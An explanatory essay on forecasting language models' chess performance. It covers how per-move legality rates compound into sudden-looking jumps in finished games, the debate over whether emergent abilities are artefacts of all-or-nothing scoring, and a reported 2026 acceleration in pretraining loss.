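If a model must make 40 legal moves to finish a game, and each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes a fraction p^40 of its games. It finishes 13 percent of them when p is 95 percent, 67 percent when p is 99 percent, and 96 percent when p is 99.9 percent. The four-point improvement from 95 to 99 percent therefore looks like a sudden jump on a chart of finished games.

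Retries change the results just as much. The table assumes that the model's attempts at a move are also independent.

| Chance that an attempt is legal | Games finished, no retries | One retry per move | Two retries per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 95% | 13% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With one retry per move, a model whose attempts are legal 90 percent of the time finishes as many games as a model at 99 percent with no retries. In practice retries help less than this, because a model that has misread the board often repeats its mistake. In Game Arena's first event, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had four attempts at each move but still lost every game of its match against o3 in fewer than eight moves.

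A model's chance of making a legal move also changes during a game. The Spectator's chess column reported that the models' openings often made sense, presumably because they were trained on so many of them, and that serious errors came later. If the first ten moves are always legal and each of the other 30 has a 95 percent chance of being legal, the model finishes 21 percent of its games, compared with 13 percent if the 95 percent chance applies to all 40 moves.

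Acher found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move in about a sixth of its games. Assuming 40 moves per game, each move had about a 99.6 percent chance of being legal. If that chance had been 95 percent, an otherwise equally strong model would have lost most of its games and appeared hopeless at chess.

In LLM Chess, 72 percent of non-reasoning models' games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, compared with 24 percent for reasoning models. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, never failed in this way in its 30 games, but it drew 27 of them and won only one, for a score of 48 percent, because it couldn't checkmate even an opponent that played random moves. A model can therefore go from 0 to about 50 percent by learning to make legal moves, then stay there until it learns to win.

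Weak play also makes games longer, which gives a model more chances to make an illegal move. GPT-4o's games lasted about 97 moves a side on average, while o3's games at its medium setting lasted 20. If each move had a 99 percent chance of being legal, a model would finish 38 percent of the longer games and 82 percent of the shorter ones. A model that learned to win faster would therefore appear more reliable, even if its error rate per move stayed the same.

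According to *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the benchmark's website, most models in 2024 either broke the rules or dragged the game out to the move limit. In 2025, the better reasoning models reliably followed the instructions and beat the opponent. Someone extrapolating from the 2024 win rates would have predicted almost no wins in 2025.

The website also reports how much of the maximum game length a model gets through before it breaks the rules. This measure rises earlier than the share of games finished. In games that would otherwise run to the limit of 100 moves, a model whose moves are legal 95 percent of the time finishes fewer than 1 percent of games but gets through 19 percent of the moves on average. At 99 percent, it finishes 37 percent of games and gets through 63 percent of the moves.

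The error rate per move is better still for extrapolation. Suppose a model's developers cut it to a third every year, from 20 percent to 6.7, 2.2 and 0.7 percent. With no retries, the share of 40-move games that the model finishes rises from almost zero to 6, 41 and 74 percent. A forecaster could predict the last two years from the first two error rates, but would have little basis for doing so from the first two shares of finished games.

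### Whether the measure creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the same argument about language models in general. Researchers had found "emergent" abilities that smaller models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this sudden change often came from the scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic as one example. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer completely right with probability p^5, so a steady rise in p produces a sharp rise in correct answers. When they counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing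 measures, one requiring an exact answer and the other requiring the model to rank the right option first.

They even created such abilities on purpose by scoring image-processing networks, whose performance improved gradually, with a strict enough threshold. The networks then appeared to gain an ability all at once.

This doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes and compared each model's test scores with how well it predicted text. On several tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the prediction error fell below a certain value, then began to rise. The threshold remained when they repeated the comparison on two of these tests using measures that give credit for putting more probability on the right answer.

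Another reply is that people may care about the all-or-nothing result. Jason Wei, who had led earlier work on emergent abilities, pointed out that the goal in many tasks is an exact answer. This is true in chess, where a model that plays 39 good moves and one illegal one loses, even if its rate of legal moves has been rising smoothly.

Both sides can be right about different questions. The win rate is the right target for forecasting when a model will start winning. But as with Elo, it is usually better to extrapolate the smoother measure, here the error rate, and then calculate the wins from the rules of the event. Forecasters can do this only if they identify and measure the error rate before the jump.

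Choosing the most probable move can also produce a jump. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30 percent to a tempting blunder and 20 percent to the best move. If the best move's probability rises by two percentage points a month and the blunder's stays the same, a model that always plays its first choice will blunder for five months and then suddenly play the best move every time. To predict this, a forecaster would need both probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues later found a similar problem with multiple-choice tests, where performance depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

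### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

A smooth measure can also break its own trend. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's average prediction error is its loss:

loss = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 40 percent, that token adds 0.92 to the total before averaging. At 50 percent it adds 0.69. Loss has no pass mark, so the arithmetic of illegal moves doesn't apply to it.

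On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare progress and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

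For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Over the nine months to November, the second line falls by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' method, this drop is a discontinuity of four to five years.

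The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on where the trend starts. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it then changed little up to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A trend that starts at GPT-4 would be nearly flat, so the discontinuity would be much larger.

Part of the break could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text was small. Some of the models divide text into tokens differently, which can change the average loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the whole pattern.

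A real break could also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate is partly catch-up and may not last. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, about a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and about three years at the old rate.

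These dates cannot be converted directly into forecasts for chess or poker, because pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers. This stage can matter a great deal for games. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecast based only on that loss would have missed the improvement in LLM Chess, where GPT-4o won one of its 30 games against the random player, while o3 won 27 at its low setting and all 30 at medium.

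Progress on other measures had already sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was still nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found no acceleration in one, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models got only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hadn't focused on this kind of work. Chess could also lag if developers focus on code and mathematics.

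The faster fall in loss is still some evidence that models will get better at games. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and a stronger starting point probably makes later training more effective. But the test text was code, so the average loss could fall a lot while the model's knowledge of chess endings stayed the same. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. To predict a chess rating, someone would have to test a series of models with similar reinforcement learning under the same rules and measure how their ratings changed as their loss fell.
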